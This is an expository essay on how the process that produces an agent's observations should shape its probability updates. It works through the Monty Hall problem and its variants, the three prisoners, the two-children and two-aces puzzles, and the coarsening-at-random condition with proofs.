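# How the process that produces an agent's observations should shape its updates

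## The difference between a fact and being told it

An agent, which may be a person or a program, updates when it revises its probabilities in response to new information. That information reaches the agent through some process. A witness chooses what to mention, for example, and a journal prints some results and rejects others. Textbooks usually leave this process out and treat what the agent learned as a bare fact. But the process can carry information of its own, and an agent that ignores it can end up with the wrong probabilities even if everything it learned is true. Statisticians met this problem in data sets with missing entries, and philosophers met it in puzzles about rational belief. The best-known example is the Monty Hall problem, which is based on a television game show.

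### The Monty Hall problem

Steve Selvin posed the Monty Hall problem in a journal in 1975, and Marilyn vos Savant made it famous in a magazine column in 1990. A contestant faces three closed doors, with a car behind one and a goat behind each of the others. The contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3, reveals a goat, and offers to let the contestant switch to door 2. Should the contestant switch?

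The version in the column has no single answer, because it describes what the host did on one occasion and omits what he would have done on others. Fallis and Lewis, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), go through the gaps and fill them in the way most readers do:

- The car is equally likely to be behind each of the three doors.
- The host knows where the car is.
- The host always opens a door other than the contestant's, always reveals a goat, and always offers the swap.
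- When both of the other doors hide goats, the host chooses between them at random, with probability 1/2 each.

In *The Monty Hall Problem is not a Probability Puzzle*, Gill (2010) describes the puzzle as a challenge in mathematical modelling and remarks that the usual textbook reasoning adds several "obvious" or "natural" assumptions before computing anything. These assumptions matter because a different answer can be correct if the host behaves differently.

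Vos Savant advised switching. Most of the about 10,000 readers who wrote in objected, including trained mathematicians. The objectors reasoned that switching should make no difference, because two closed doors remain, the two started out equally likely, and the host could have revealed a goat wherever the car was.

### Two ways to update

A probability can stand for a degree of belief, a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Bets give the number a meaning. If an agent's degree of belief that the car is behind door 1 is 1/3, the agent regards one dollar as a fair price for a ticket that pays three dollars if the car is there.

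A *world* is one complete way things could be, as far as the question at hand is concerned. The contestant's question is where the car is, so there are three worlds, each with probability 1/3. The conditional probability of A given B is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

the share of B's probability that also belongs to A. To condition on B is to adopt P(A | B) as the new probability of A. In practice the agent deletes every world in which B is false and rescales the rest, keeping their proportions, until they add up to 1. Since P(A and B) also equals P(B | A) × P(A), the same quantity has a second form, Bayes' rule:

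P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B).

This form helps when A is a hypothesis and B is evidence, because people often find it easier to judge how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence.

Let B be the fact that door 3 hides a goat. The contestant deletes the world with the car behind door 3. This leaves two worlds at 1/3 each, which the contestant rescales to 1/2 each. This is the *naive update*, which conditions on the stated fact alone. Fallis and Lewis take the same recipe (assign probabilities, eliminate, rescale) from an educational video about another puzzle and show that it produces the objectors' answer here.

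The arithmetic is correct, but B is the wrong event. The contestant learned that door 3 hides a goat by seeing the host open door 3, and the host opening the door is a different event from the door hiding a goat. A *report* is what the agent is shown or told, treated as an event distinct from the fact it states. The *reporting procedure* is the rule, possibly random, that determines which report the agent gets in each world; much of the literature calls it a "protocol". Under the assumptions above, the host's procedure is to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, door 2 if the car is behind door 3, and either one with probability 1/2 if the car is behind door 1.

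The *full update* means conditioning on having received this report under this reporting procedure. To do this, the contestant lists pairs, each made up of a world and a report.

| Car is behind | Host opens | Probability of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 | 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 |
| Door 1 | Door 3 | 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 |
| Door 2 | Door 3 | 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 |
| Door 3 | Door 2 | 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 |

The host opened door 3, which rules out the first and last rows. The two remaining rows have probabilities 1/6 and 1/3, which add up to 1/2. Dividing each by 1/2 gives 1/3 for door 1 and 2/3 for door 2, so staying wins with probability 1/3 and switching wins with probability 2/3. Bayes' rule gives the same result. If the car is behind door 1, the host opens door 3 with probability 1/2. The prior probability that the car is behind door 1 is 1/3, and the overall probability that the host opens door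 3 is 1/2. The posterior probability that the car is behind door 1 is therefore (1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2) = 1/3.

The two answers differ because they count different games. Suppose 600 contestants pick door 1, and the car is behind each door in exactly 200 games. Door 3 hides a goat in 400 games, and the car is behind door 1 in half of them, which gives the naive answer. But the host opens door 3 in only 300 of those games. In the other 100, the car is behind door 1 and the host opens door 2. The naive update includes these 100 games, even though a contestant who sees door 3 open can't be in any of them.

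In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern call the set of worlds the naive space. Their "sophisticated space" is a larger set, in which each element combines a world with everything the agent observes in it. Updating in either space means deleting elements and rescaling the probabilities of the rest, so only the set of elements differs. They also point out that the distinction doesn't depend on whether probabilities are beliefs or frequencies. A viewer who had watched the show for many weeks could fill in the table above from observed frequencies, and would still have to choose between the two spaces.

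### From total evidence to protocols

A philosophical principle older than the game show covers part of this. Rudolf Carnap, who tried to build a logic of inductive reasoning, stated a requirement of total evidence in the 1940s and again in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, Carnap took P(H | E) to be an agent's fair betting rate on a hypothesis H only when E is all the agent's relevant evidence. He placed the requirement in the methodology of induction, the instructions for using the logic. Fallis and Lewis say the naive update violates this requirement because the contestant knows that the host opened door 3 but conditions on something weaker.

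The diagnosis is correct but incomplete. A contestant who includes the host's action in E still needs a probability for that action in each world, and including all the evidence does not supply one. Glenn Shafer, a statistician, made this gap the focus of a 1985 article on conditional probability. In *Comment*, Shafer (2021) restates the thesis that updating on B is legitimate only if a protocol specified beforehand that B was one of the things the agent might learn.

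Shafer's argument in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* depends on the order of events. In the eighteenth century, Abraham de Moivre used bets in a game where one event is settled before another to justify multiplying probabilities. If B comes first, the probability of both A and B is the probability of B times the probability of A once B has happened. Thomas Bayes extended this reasoning to cases where A is settled first and the agent hears about B while A is still hidden. Shafer objects that this extension requires the agent to judge that its learning of B was independent of the uncertainties in a bet on A that is called off if B fails. In the Monty Hall problem, that judgement would be false, because the car is in place before the host acts and the agent learns about door 3 from the host, whose choice depends on where the car is.

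Shafer represents a protocol as a tree that branches with each new observation. Three yes-or-no observations in a fixed order can produce 8 sequences of answers. Any set of these sequences is an event, so there are 2^8 = 256 events, but the tree has only 7 nodes before the last answer comes in. Only a node can represent everything the agent has learned at some moment, so the agent will never be able to condition on most of the events, even though the formula for conditional probability is defined for nearly all of them.

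An older puzzle with the same structure as Monty Hall shows what goes wrong without a protocol. In Shafer's version, from *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992), Art knows that one of three prisoners, Art, Bob or Carl, will be executed, and gives each a probability of 1/3. A guard who may not reveal Art's fate agrees to name one prisoner who will go free. Whether the guard names Bob or Carl, the naive update raises Art's probability of execution to 1/2, so Art could worsen his prospects just by asking. This cannot be right, because an agent's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities it may move to, weighted by how likely each report is. Here that average is 1/2, but Art's current probability is 1/3.

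If Art assumes that the guard would choose between Bob and Carl at random, the full update leaves his probability at 1/3. But if he knows nothing about how the guard would choose, Shafer writes, "Art has no way of making a good Bayesian argument". Shafer adds that always conditioning on whatever comes along may let the people who supply the information manipulate an agent.

### A new rule or the old one

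Whether all this amends the rule of conditioning or only applies it properly is a matter of dispute. Hutchison (1999), in *What Are Conditional Probabilities Conditional Upon?*, argues for an amendment. He writes Y for an outcome and Y* for the observer's having found out that Y, and proposes to replace P(X and Y) / P(Y) with

P(X and Y*) / P(Y*).

Suppose a contestant in the Monty Hall problem has picked door 1. Let X be "the car is behind door 1", Y be "door 3 hides a goat", and Y* be "the host reveals a goat behind door 3". The probability of X given Y is (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2, but the probability of X given Y* is (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3.

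A defender of the old rule can reply that it was meant only for an agent's total evidence, and that Y was not the contestant's total evidence. Hutchison designed a thought experiment to block this reply. Eve draws one coin at random from eight, of which two have heads on both sides, two have tails on both sides, and four are ordinary. She takes the coin behind a screen and comes back with one face showing. Adam has known from the start that she will show a tail whenever she can. He sees a head. Applied to "the coin has at least one head", the old rule gives a probability of (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3 that the coin is two-headed. The right answer is 1, because Eve would have shown a tail if there had been one. Adam knew the procedure before the draw, so Hutchison argues that the only relevant thing he learned on seeing the coin was that it has a head. If so, Adam has met the total-evidence requirement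 and the old rule still gives the wrong answer.

The argument is ingenious, but it depends on one description of what Adam learned. He also learned that Eve had shown him a head, and conditioning on that event by the old formula gives 1. *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty* (2010) takes this approach, treating neglect of the protocol as "a standard error in implementing Bayesian updating" and having the agent update on the fact that it learned this proposition out of the many it might have learned. Hutchison largely concedes the mathematical point. His formula has the same form as the standard one once the chance process includes the observation as well as the draw.

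Hutchison's better argument for a separate rule is that the ambiguity misleads competent people. The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach had argued that any evidence that follows logically from a hypothesis must support it, leaving aside extreme probabilities. Hutchison offers a counterexample from an office during a flu epidemic. He is 20% confident that both secretaries are away, and then he finds a note that one of them is. "At least one is away" follows from "both are away", so as a bare fact it could only raise his confidence that both are. But the other secretary most likely wrote the note, so his confidence collapses. The dispute is about wording, since both sides compute the same answers once they agree on which event to condition on. The wording still matters in practice, because someone who has only the formula has no reminder to ask how the evidence arrived.

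### Why an agent might keep the small space

Shafer's disagreement with orthodox Bayesians is substantive. They commonly reply that an agent should condition on everything it has learned, including the fact that it learned it. He answers that this already presupposes a protocol, and that often nobody can provide a probability model of the agent's entire learning process.

Grünwald and Halpern see the same difficulty and give it as a reason why the naive space remains appealing. The probabilities in the larger space may be unknown, as with the guard's choice between two names. Sometimes even its elements are unclear. A lost soldier who radios headquarters can hardly list every possible reply in advance, and may see the need for such a list only after hearing an odd reply.

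The size of the space is a further obstacle. Grünwald and Halpern imagine a computer system that has to work out which of 100 people have a disease. A world is a string of 100 zeros and ones, so there are 2^100 worlds, about 1.3 × 10^30. The system receives statements such as "at least 7 people have the disease", each of which picks out a set of worlds. It cannot list all the worlds consistent with these statements. It could store the statements instead, but checking a world against all of them may be hard, and they may eventually take up too much space. These problems arise even in the small space, which contains only worlds. The larger space pairs each world with every statement the system might have received in it. If any set of worlds can be the content of a statement, there are 2^(2^100) possible statements.

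Statisticians make similar compromises. *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence* observes that many statistical procedures used in practice leave out part of the experimental evidence because using all of it would be too unwieldy, and treats this as an objection to Carnap's ideal of total evidence.

An agent that stays in the small space relies on the naive update being close enough to the full one. The two updates are identical when the report is equally probable in every world compatible with it. Shafer, in the 1992 response, accepts a looser condition. He holds that a Bayesian argument without a protocol can still persuade, provided the choice of information to condition on is not systematically biased. The guard's report does not meet this condition, since whatever he says leaves Art among those who may die. Shafer wanted to state the condition more precisely, but the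 only obvious way he found was to specify a random mechanism that selects the information, which would require the protocol that the agent does not have.

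## Writing down the procedure and computing the update

The contestant who listed pairs of car positions and host actions was following a general method. It works for any reporting procedure that the agent can describe:

1. List the worlds and give each its prior probability.
2. List the reports the agent could receive in each world. Silence counts as a report if the source might have stayed silent.
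3. Give each report a probability in each world. Within one world these probabilities must add up to 1.
4. Multiply each of them by the prior probability of its world, which gives the probability of the pair.
5. Delete every pair whose report differs from the one received, and rescale the rest until they add up to 1.

Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024), in *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*, turn steps like these into a small programming notation. One line draws the world at random, the next draws the report depending on the world, and a third removes the outcomes that conflict with the observation. They argue that many disputes about such puzzles come from assumptions that ordinary wording hides, and end once someone has to write down how the report depends on the world.

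If all the worlds start out equally probable, step 4 doesn't change the proportions, so each world's posterior probability is proportional to the report's probability in that world. *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl* (Rosenthal, 2008) calls this rule the Proportionality Principle. In one of its examples, either Alice or Betty is in the shower, with equal probability, and someone outside hears singing. Alice always sings and Betty sings a quarter of the time, so the probability that it is Alice is 4/5. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a report is under one hypothesis than under another, and here it is 4. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds.

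### Changing the host

The following games differ only in the host's procedure. In each, the contestant has picked door 1, the car was equally likely to be placed behind any door, and the host has just opened door 3 to reveal a goat.

Suppose the host has a favourite door. If the car is behind door 1 he can open either of the others, and he opens door 3 with probability q and door 2 with probability 1 − q. In all other respects he follows the standard rules. The pair "car behind door 1, host opens door 3" then has probability q/3, and the pair "car behind door 2, host opens door 3" has probability 1/3. Staying wins with probability

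(q/3) / (q/3 + 1/3) = q / (1 + q),

and switching wins with probability 1/(1 + q). Coutinho, Massad and Oliveira (2018), in *Monty Hall problem revisited once more*, derive this result and work through the extremes. A host with q = 0 opens door 3 only when he has no choice, so by opening it he gives the car away, and switching is certain to win. With q = 1 he opens door 3 whenever he can. He would have opened it with the car behind door 1 or door 2, and the chances are equal. The standard game is the case q = 1/2. Staying never does better than 1/2 for any q, so a contestant facing this kind of host has nothing to lose by switching.

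Gill's *Monty Hall problem* derives the same answer from odds. The prior odds on door 1 are 1 to 2. If the car is elsewhere, it is equally likely to be behind door 2 or door 3, so the host opens door 3 half the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore q divided by 1/2, or 2q, which makes the posterior odds q to 1.

The host's bias affects the chance that staying wins in a single game, but not the average over many games. The host opens door 3 with probability (1 + q)/3, and staying then wins with probability q/(1 + q). He opens door 2 with probability (2 − q)/3, and staying then wins with probability (1 − q)/(2 − q). The weighted average of these chances of winning is 1/3 whatever q is. A contestant who switches in every game of a long series therefore wins two thirds of them. Coutinho and colleagues point out that the same is true of a contestant who has to commit to switching before any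 door opens.

In Rosenthal's version, the host doesn't use his knowledge at all. He slips on a banana peel and knocks open one of the two other doors, which happens to hide a goat. The list of possible reports grows, because he might have exposed the car. If he is equally likely to hit either door, "door 3 opens and shows a goat" has probability 1/2 whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2, so staying and switching each win with probability 1/2. The naive update gives the same number, but someone who uses it has not checked that the report is equally probable in both cases. According to Gill, Craig Whitaker, the reader whose letter prompted vos Savant's column, wrote that he had worked out one situation in which Monty knows what is behind the doors and one in which he doesn't, and that switching helps in only one of them.

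The usual wording also leaves open whether the host always offers the switch. *What's So Hard about the Monty Hall Problem?* (2024) considers a host who opens a door and makes the offer only when the first guess was right. An offer then means that the car is behind door 1, and switching always loses. A milder host always makes the offer after a right guess and makes it with probability r after a wrong one. Staying then wins with probability 1/(1 + 2r), so staying and switching do equally well when r = 1/2. A host whose offer depends on the first guess is closer to the television show than the host in the standard puzzle is. Gill reports that Monty Hall wrote to Selvin that he offered the switch only occasionally, depending on whether the player's first choice was good or bad.

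The table gives the probability of the whole report (door 3 opens, a goat appears, the host offers the switch) in each of the two worlds that remain possible.

| Host's procedure | Car behind door 1 | Car behind door 2 | Staying wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Avoids door 3 if he can (q = 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Opens door 3 if he can (q = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Opens door 2 or 3 blindly | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
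| Makes the offer only after a right guess | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

The formula also applies to the three prisoners. Art's fate corresponds to the picked door, the execution to the car, and naming a man who will go free to opening a door. Here q is the probability that the guard names Bob when Art is the one to die. Grünwald and Halpern describe a jailer who never says one of the names if he can avoid it. If Art's guard avoids Carl's name in this way but still says "Carl", Art knows that he is safe. Neufeld and Finnestad (2021), in *One game show, two boys, two aces, three prisoners*, credit the computer scientist Judea Pearl with distinguishing the fact from the report in this puzzle by giving the report its own variable.

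### Two children, and a boy born on a Tuesday

A parent of two children has at least one boy. What is the probability that both are boys? The sexes of the older and younger child define four possible worlds, each with probability 1/4 if the sexes are independent and equally likely. The puzzle is ambiguous because at least two procedures could have produced the information. In one, someone asks the parent "Is there a boy?" and the parent answers truthfully. In another, the parent picks one of the children at random and volunteers that child's sex.

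| Older, younger | Parent answers "yes" | Parent volunteers "boy" |
|---|---|---|
| Boy, boy | 1 | 1 |
| Boy, girl | 1 | 1/2 |
| Girl, boy | 1 | 1/2 |
| Girl, girl | 0 | 0 |
| **Posterior for two boys** | **1/3** | **1/2** |

Rosenthal notes that glimpsing one child through a window works like the second procedure, provided either child was equally likely to come into view. Meeting the parent at a gathering for parents of boy scouts is closer to the first. The encounter alone doesn't determine the answer, though. When an acquaintance meets a father out walking with his son, the answer is 1/2 if the father chose which child to take at random, and 1/3 if fathers in that town always take a son when they have one.

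Vos Savant defended 1/3 with a survey of readers who had exactly two children, at least one of them a boy. Of the 17,946 who replied, 35.9% had two boys. The survey is good evidence about the first procedure, but it can't help us choose between the two procedures. Neufeld and Finnestad observe that such surveys select families in the same way as the calculation that gives 1/3.

In a stranger version of the puzzle, someone asks "Do you have a boy who was born on a Tuesday?" and the parent says yes. If all days of the week are equally likely and independent of sex, there are 14 kinds of child and 14 × 14 = 196 equally probable worlds. The parent would say yes in 27 of them. In 14 of these, one child is a girl and the other is a boy born on a Tuesday. In the other 13, both children are boys and at least one was born on a Tuesday (both in one world, only the older in six, only the younger in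 six). The probability of two boys is therefore 13/27, or about 0.48.

The seemingly irrelevant day moves the answer from 1/3 almost to 1/2 because a family with two boys has two chances to include a boy born on a Tuesday, and few such families have both boys born on a Tuesday. If the trait has n equally likely values instead of seven, the same count gives (2n − 1)/(4n − 1), which equals 1/3 when n = 1 and approaches 1/2 as the trait gets rarer.

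If the parent picks a child at random and volunteers the child's sex and day of birth, the report "a boy, born on a Tuesday" has probability 1 in the one world with two Tuesday boys, and 1/2 in the other 12 worlds with two boys and in the 14 mixed ones. The two-boy worlds contribute 1 + 6 = 7 and the mixed worlds also contribute 7, so the probability that both children are boys is 1/2, the same as if the parent had mentioned only the sex.

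In a third conversation, someone asks whether there is a boy, the parent says yes, and then the parent picks a boy (at random if there are two) and mentions his day of birth. In the mixed worlds the parent has only one boy to talk about, so those 14 worlds now count in full. The two-boy worlds still contribute 7, so the probability of two boys is 7/21 = 1/3. This differs from the first two answers, although all three parents truthfully told their listener about a boy born on a Tuesday.

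### Two aces

Shafer used a card puzzle in his 1985 article to make the case for protocols. The deck has four cards: the ace and deuce of spades and of hearts. A player holds two of them, so there are six equally probable hands, one of which contains both aces. If a dealer asks "Do you have an ace?" and the player says yes, five hands remain and the probability of two aces is 1/5. If the dealer asks "Do you have the ace of spades?" and the player says yes, three hands remain and the probability is 1/3.

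Suppose the player admits to an ace and then names one. A player with one ace names it, and a player with both names one at random. The player says "spades". The probability that the player holds both aces is still 1/5. A yes to the second question would have raised it to 1/3, although the dealer would have learned the same fact, that the player holds the ace of spades. The table compares the procedures and adds one in which the dealer turns up one of the player's cards at random and sees the ace of spades.

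| Hand | Player says yes to "the ace of spades?" | Player names spades | Dealer turns up the ace of spades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both aces | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ace and deuce of spades | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Ace of spades, deuce of hearts | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Any other hand | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Posterior for two aces** | **1/3** | **1/5** | **1/3** |

When the player says "spades", the hand with both aces gets only half weight, because its holder would have said "hearts" half the time. The probability of both aces stays at 1/5, as it was after the answer to the first question. This result depends on the player choosing at random which of the two aces to name. If a player with both aces names spades with probability q, the posterior on hearing "spades" is q/(q + 2), which is 1/3 for someone who always prefers spades and 0 for someone who always prefers hearts.

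### Shortcuts that fail on nearby cases

Few people who explain Monty Hall write out the table. Fallis and Lewis collected explanations from mathematicians, philosophers and educational videos and found three recurring shortcut arguments. All three give the correct answer for the original game but wrong answers when the game changes slightly.

One of them, which Rosenthal calls the "Shaky Solution", runs as follows. Door 1 had a 1/3 chance of hiding the car. The contestant knew that the host would open another door and reveal a goat, so seeing him do it gives the contestant no information about door 1. The probability for door 1 therefore stays at 1/3, and the remaining 2/3 must belong to door 2.

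Rosenthal tests this argument on the host who slips, which isn't quite fair, because a contestant facing that host didn't know that a goat would appear. The host who opens door 3 whenever he can is a better test. Door 1 still starts at 1/3, and the contestant still knows that the host will open another door and reveal a goat. Yet once the host opens door 3, the probability that the car is behind door 1 is 1/2. Both premises are true, but the conclusion that door 1 stays at 1/3 is false, so the argument is invalid.

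The contestant knew in advance that door 2 or door 3 would open. That event has probability 1 wherever the car is, so it cannot change any belief. The contestant then saw door 3 open, which has probability q if the car is behind door 1 and probability 1/2 if it is elsewhere. The probability of door 1 stays at 1/3 only if q = 1/2, and the argument includes no assumption about how the host chooses.

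The shortcut also fails with the standard host if the car is not equally likely to be behind each door. Fallis and Lewis give doors 1, 2 and 3 prior probabilities of 1/3, 2/15 and 8/15. If the contestant picks door 1, the probability that the car is there and the host opens door 3 is 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/30. If the car is behind door 2, the host has to open door 3, so this combination has probability 2/15 × 1 = 4/30. Staying therefore wins with probability 5/9 when the host opens door 3. Jason Rosenhouse, who wrote a book on the Monty Hall problem, claimed to have proved that the probability of the first choice does not change even when the priors are unequal, but in this example it rises from 1/3 to 5/9.

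A weaker version of the shortcut wrongly says that door 1 stays at 1/3 because the host was not allowed to open it. The host who opens a door blindly is a counterexample, and so is an ordinary search for keys. Someone who finds nothing in their pockets should become more confident that the keys are in the car, even if they were never going to search the car.

The remaining shortcut is to argue that switching wins whenever the first choice was wrong, which happens two times in three. This argument is sound for a contestant who must decide before a door opens, but it doesn't settle what to do after door 3 has opened. Similarly, a boxing champion's excellent record is no reason to bet on the champion after a bad medical report on the day of the fight. The common advice to play the game a few hundred times and count the wins has the same gap, unless the count includes only the games in which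 the contestant picked door 1 and the host opened door 3.

Someone could defend the shortcuts as incomplete rather than invalid, because they take the standard rules for granted. Fallis and Lewis reply that the missing part is most of the argument, and that an audience who never saw it has no good reason to believe the conclusion. They seem right about the audience, but the gap may be easier to close than they suggest. Gill's article gives nearly the same argument and adds that the door numbers are arbitrary from the contestant's point of view, so the chance that the car is behind door 1 cannot depend on which other door the host opened. This step makes the argument valid and shows that it does not cover a host who favours one door.

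### How mistakes show

Two checks catch most errors of this kind. The first is to add up the report probabilities within each world, which should total 1. An agent who makes the naive update in Monty Hall in effect gives probability 1 to every true statement of the form "this door hides a goat". If the car is behind door 1, the statements about doors 2 and 3 each get probability 1, for a total of 2, although the host will open only one of those doors. A total below 1 means a report is missing from the list, often silence or the host's decision to make no offer.

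For the second check, the agent works out what it would have believed after each of the other possible reports. If every report would move a belief in the same direction, there is a mistake somewhere, as when either name raised Art's fear of execution. In the card game, someone who answers 1/3 on hearing "spades" would also answer 1/3 on hearing "hearts", so they could have moved from 1/5 to 1/3 before the player spoke.

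Both checks apply to an argument about the Tuesday boy that Neufeld and Finnestad take from the psychologist Ruma Falk. The argument mistakenly treats seven yes-or-no questions, one for each day of the week, as a single procedure. According to the argument, the answer would be 13/27 for any named day, and every boy was born on some day, so the probability of two boys given at least one should have been 13/27 all along. But 13/27 is the answer for a question about one named day. A parent with one son born on a Tuesday and another born on a Friday would answer yes to two of the questions, so in that world the probabilities of the seven "reports" add up to 2. The yes answers have a total probability of 7 × 27/196 = 189/196, although only 147 of the 196 worlds contain a boy. The extra 42 is the number of worlds with two boys born on different days, which the argument counts twice.

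Neither check shows whether the probabilities in the table are right. Suppose an agent assumes that the host opens door 3 whenever he can, but he actually flips a coin when he has a choice. The probabilities for each world in the agent's table still add up to 1. The agent's probability for door 1 becomes 1/2 if door 3 opens, which has probability 2/3, and 0 if door 2 opens, so the average is 1/3, as it should be. But the agent will be wrong about door 1 whichever door opens.

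## When the procedure can be ignored

The naive update lets an agent update without describing the reporting procedure. In 1991 the statisticians Daniel Heitjan and Donald Rubin published the condition under which this shortcut is safe, which they called *coarsening at random* (CAR). It holds when a report is equally probable in every world compatible with it.

In coarsening, some mechanism replaces the true world with a set of worlds that includes it, and the agent sees only the set. A questionnaire that asks for the decade of birth coarsens the year 1957 to "the 1950s". A host who reveals a goat behind door 3 coarsens the car's position to "door 1 or door 2". The coarsening is "at random" if the chance of getting a given set doesn't depend on which of its members is the true world.

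### The proof

Let U be the set of worlds compatible with a report, and let "report U" be the event that the agent receives that report. Reports are true, so the agent never receives U in a world outside U. For a world w in U with a prior above zero, Bayes' rule gives the full update:

P(w | report U) = P(report U | w) × P(w) / P(report U).

The naive update is P(w | U) = P(w) / P(U).

Suppose first that CAR holds, so that P(report U | w) is the same number a for every w in U. Adding up the probabilities of all the pairs that contain this report gives P(report U) = a × P(U). Bayes' rule then becomes

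P(w | report U) = a × P(w) / (a × P(U)) = P(w) / P(U),

which is the naive update.

Now suppose instead that the two updates agree for every w in U. Setting them equal and cancelling P(w) leaves

P(report U | w) = P(report U) / P(U).

The right-hand side doesn't contain w, so the report is equally probable in every world in U, which is the CAR condition. The two updates therefore agree exactly when CAR holds.

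An agent can ignore the procedure even when a is small, as long as a is the same in every world in U. For example, a source might report U only one time in a thousand in each of those worlds.

The proof concerns one report at a time. Jaeger (2005), in *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference*, distinguishes this local condition from a global one that covers every report the agent might receive. The local condition is enough to justify an update on the report that actually came, but an agent needs the global one to justify following the naive rule as a standing policy. For example, if the host opens door 3 whenever he can, the naive update is right when he opens door 3 but wrong when he opens door 2, because he opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3. From here on, a procedure satisfies CAR if every report it can produce does.

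### Reports that overlap

If no two possible reports can be true together, CAR holds automatically. Each world is compatible with only one report, so the agent receives that report with probability 1 in every world where it is true. This is why conditioning on the bare fact worked for direct questions about children and cards. When a parent has to answer "Is there a boy?", yes and no can't both be true. But if the parent picks a child and volunteers its sex, "boy" and "girl" are both true in a family with one child of each sex. Grünwald and Halpern prove that whenever two reports can be true together, some procedure violates CAR, so only non-overlapping reports guarantee it.

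With exactly two reports, overlap nearly always rules CAR out. Suppose the source sometimes reports U and sometimes reports V. In a world where only U is true, the source must report U, so CAR requires it to report U with probability 1 in the overlap as well. By the same reasoning, if V is ever true alone, CAR requires the source to report V with probability 1 in the overlap. The source gives only one report, so both probabilities can't be 1. If only one of the reports is ever true alone, CAR forces the source to give that report every time, which contradicts the assumption that it sometimes gives the other. CAR can therefore hold only if the overlap has probability 0, which makes the reports separate in practice, or probability 1. In Monty Hall, the reports overlap when the car is behind the contestant's own door, which has probability 1/3, so no host who follows the usual rules can make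 the naive update right for both of the doors he might open.

The fair die in *Robust Probability Updating* by van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2016) has the same structure. Someone rolls it out of sight and announces either "1, 2, 3 or 4" or "3, 4, 5 or 6", choosing with a fair coin when both are true. After the first announcement, the naive update gives the number 3 a probability of 1/4. But in 6,000 rolls, the roller makes that announcement about 3,000 times. A 3 comes up about 1,000 times and leads to that announcement about 500 times, so the correct probability is 500/3,000, or 1/6.

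Three overlapping reports leave more room. Jaeger describes a host who opens a door to help the contestant before she has told him her choice. Suppose he always does this, and always reveals a goat. He can now open any of the three doors, so there are three possible reports, "not door 1", "not door 2" and "not door 3", and exactly two of them are true wherever the car is. Let g1, g2 and g3 be the probabilities of these reports in the worlds where they are true. Under CAR each is a single number, and in each world the two that apply must add up to 1:

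- Car behind door 1: g2 + g3 = 1
- Car behind door 2: g1 + g3 = 1
- Car behind door 3: g1 + g2 = 1

Adding the three lines gives g1 + g2 + g3 = 3/2, and subtracting each line from this total gives g1 = g2 = g3 = 1/2. A host who flips a fair coin between the two goat doors therefore satisfies CAR. If he opens door 3, the contestant can delete it and give the other doors 1/2 each, even if she has privately chosen door 1. In the standard game, the host can't open the door she chose, so CAR fails.

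Only these probabilities work. If the host opened door 3 with probability 0.6 whenever it hid a goat, the first two lines would require 0.4 for each of the other doors, and the third line would add up to 0.8 instead of 1. The prior makes no difference. If the coin is fair, the naive update is right even when the car has a 90% chance of being behind door 1.

Grünwald and Halpern work out every arrangement of three reports in which CAR can hold, assuming the source sometimes gives each one. In one kind of arrangement, the same number of reports (one, two or all three) is true in every possible world. In the other, every possible world is one where either a particular report is the only true one or the other two are both true, and that particular report is the same in every world.

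### The matrix test

The three equations are an instance of a general test. Grünwald and Halpern group together the worlds that no report can tell apart and draw up a matrix with a row for each group and a column for each report. An entry is 1 if the report is true in that group and 0 otherwise. The standard game looks like this:

| Car is behind | "Not door 2" | "Not door 3" |
|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 1 | 1 |
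| Door 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Door 3 | 1 | 0 |

The test is whether each column can be given a number, zero or above, so that the numbers of the true reports in every row add up to 1. Each number is the probability of that report, which under CAR must be the same in every row where the report is true. Here the second and third rows require 1 for each column, which makes the first row add up to 2, so the test fails.

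The prior matters only in determining which rows have positive probability. So for a given set of possible worlds, either no procedure satisfies CAR or one exists for every prior on those worlds. With n reports there can be up to 2^n − 1 rows, each giving an equation in the same n unknowns, so the equations often have no solution.

Some failures of CAR can be spotted without solving anything. If every report that is true in one world is also true in a second world, and the second has at least one more, CAR requires the extra reports to have probability zero, so it fails if the source ever gives them. In the table, every report in the row for door 2 is also in the row for door 1, which has at least one more.

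Jaeger shows that this check misses some cases and gives a test that catches all of them. One missed case has six reports and five worlds. Each report is true in exactly one of the first two worlds and exactly one of the other three. Three reports are true in each of the first two worlds, and two in each of the others. Under CAR, the probabilities of the reports true in each world must sum to 1, so the six probabilities would sum to 2 across the first two worlds and 3 across the others. CAR is therefore impossible, although no row is contained in another. The full test compares lists of worlds, with repeats allowed, by counting how often each report is true across a list. Two lists with identical counts must be equally long. If one list has a lower count for some report and a higher count for none, it must be shorter. CAR is possible, with every report in use, exactly when all pairs of lists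 pass.

### Procedures that satisfy it

An agent can't tell from an equation what a suitable source would look like. Grünwald and Halpern describe two mechanisms that an experimenter could run. The experimenter can choose which sensor to consult but not what it shows.

The first procedure, CARgen, uses several sensors, each of which divides the possible worlds into readings that don't overlap. The experimenter picks a sensor by chance, independently of the true world, and reports its reading. CAR holds because, in every world where a report is true, its probability is the same: the total probability of picking a sensor that has it among its readings. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to ask "Is it an even number?" or "Is it above three?" about a hidden die is running CARgen.

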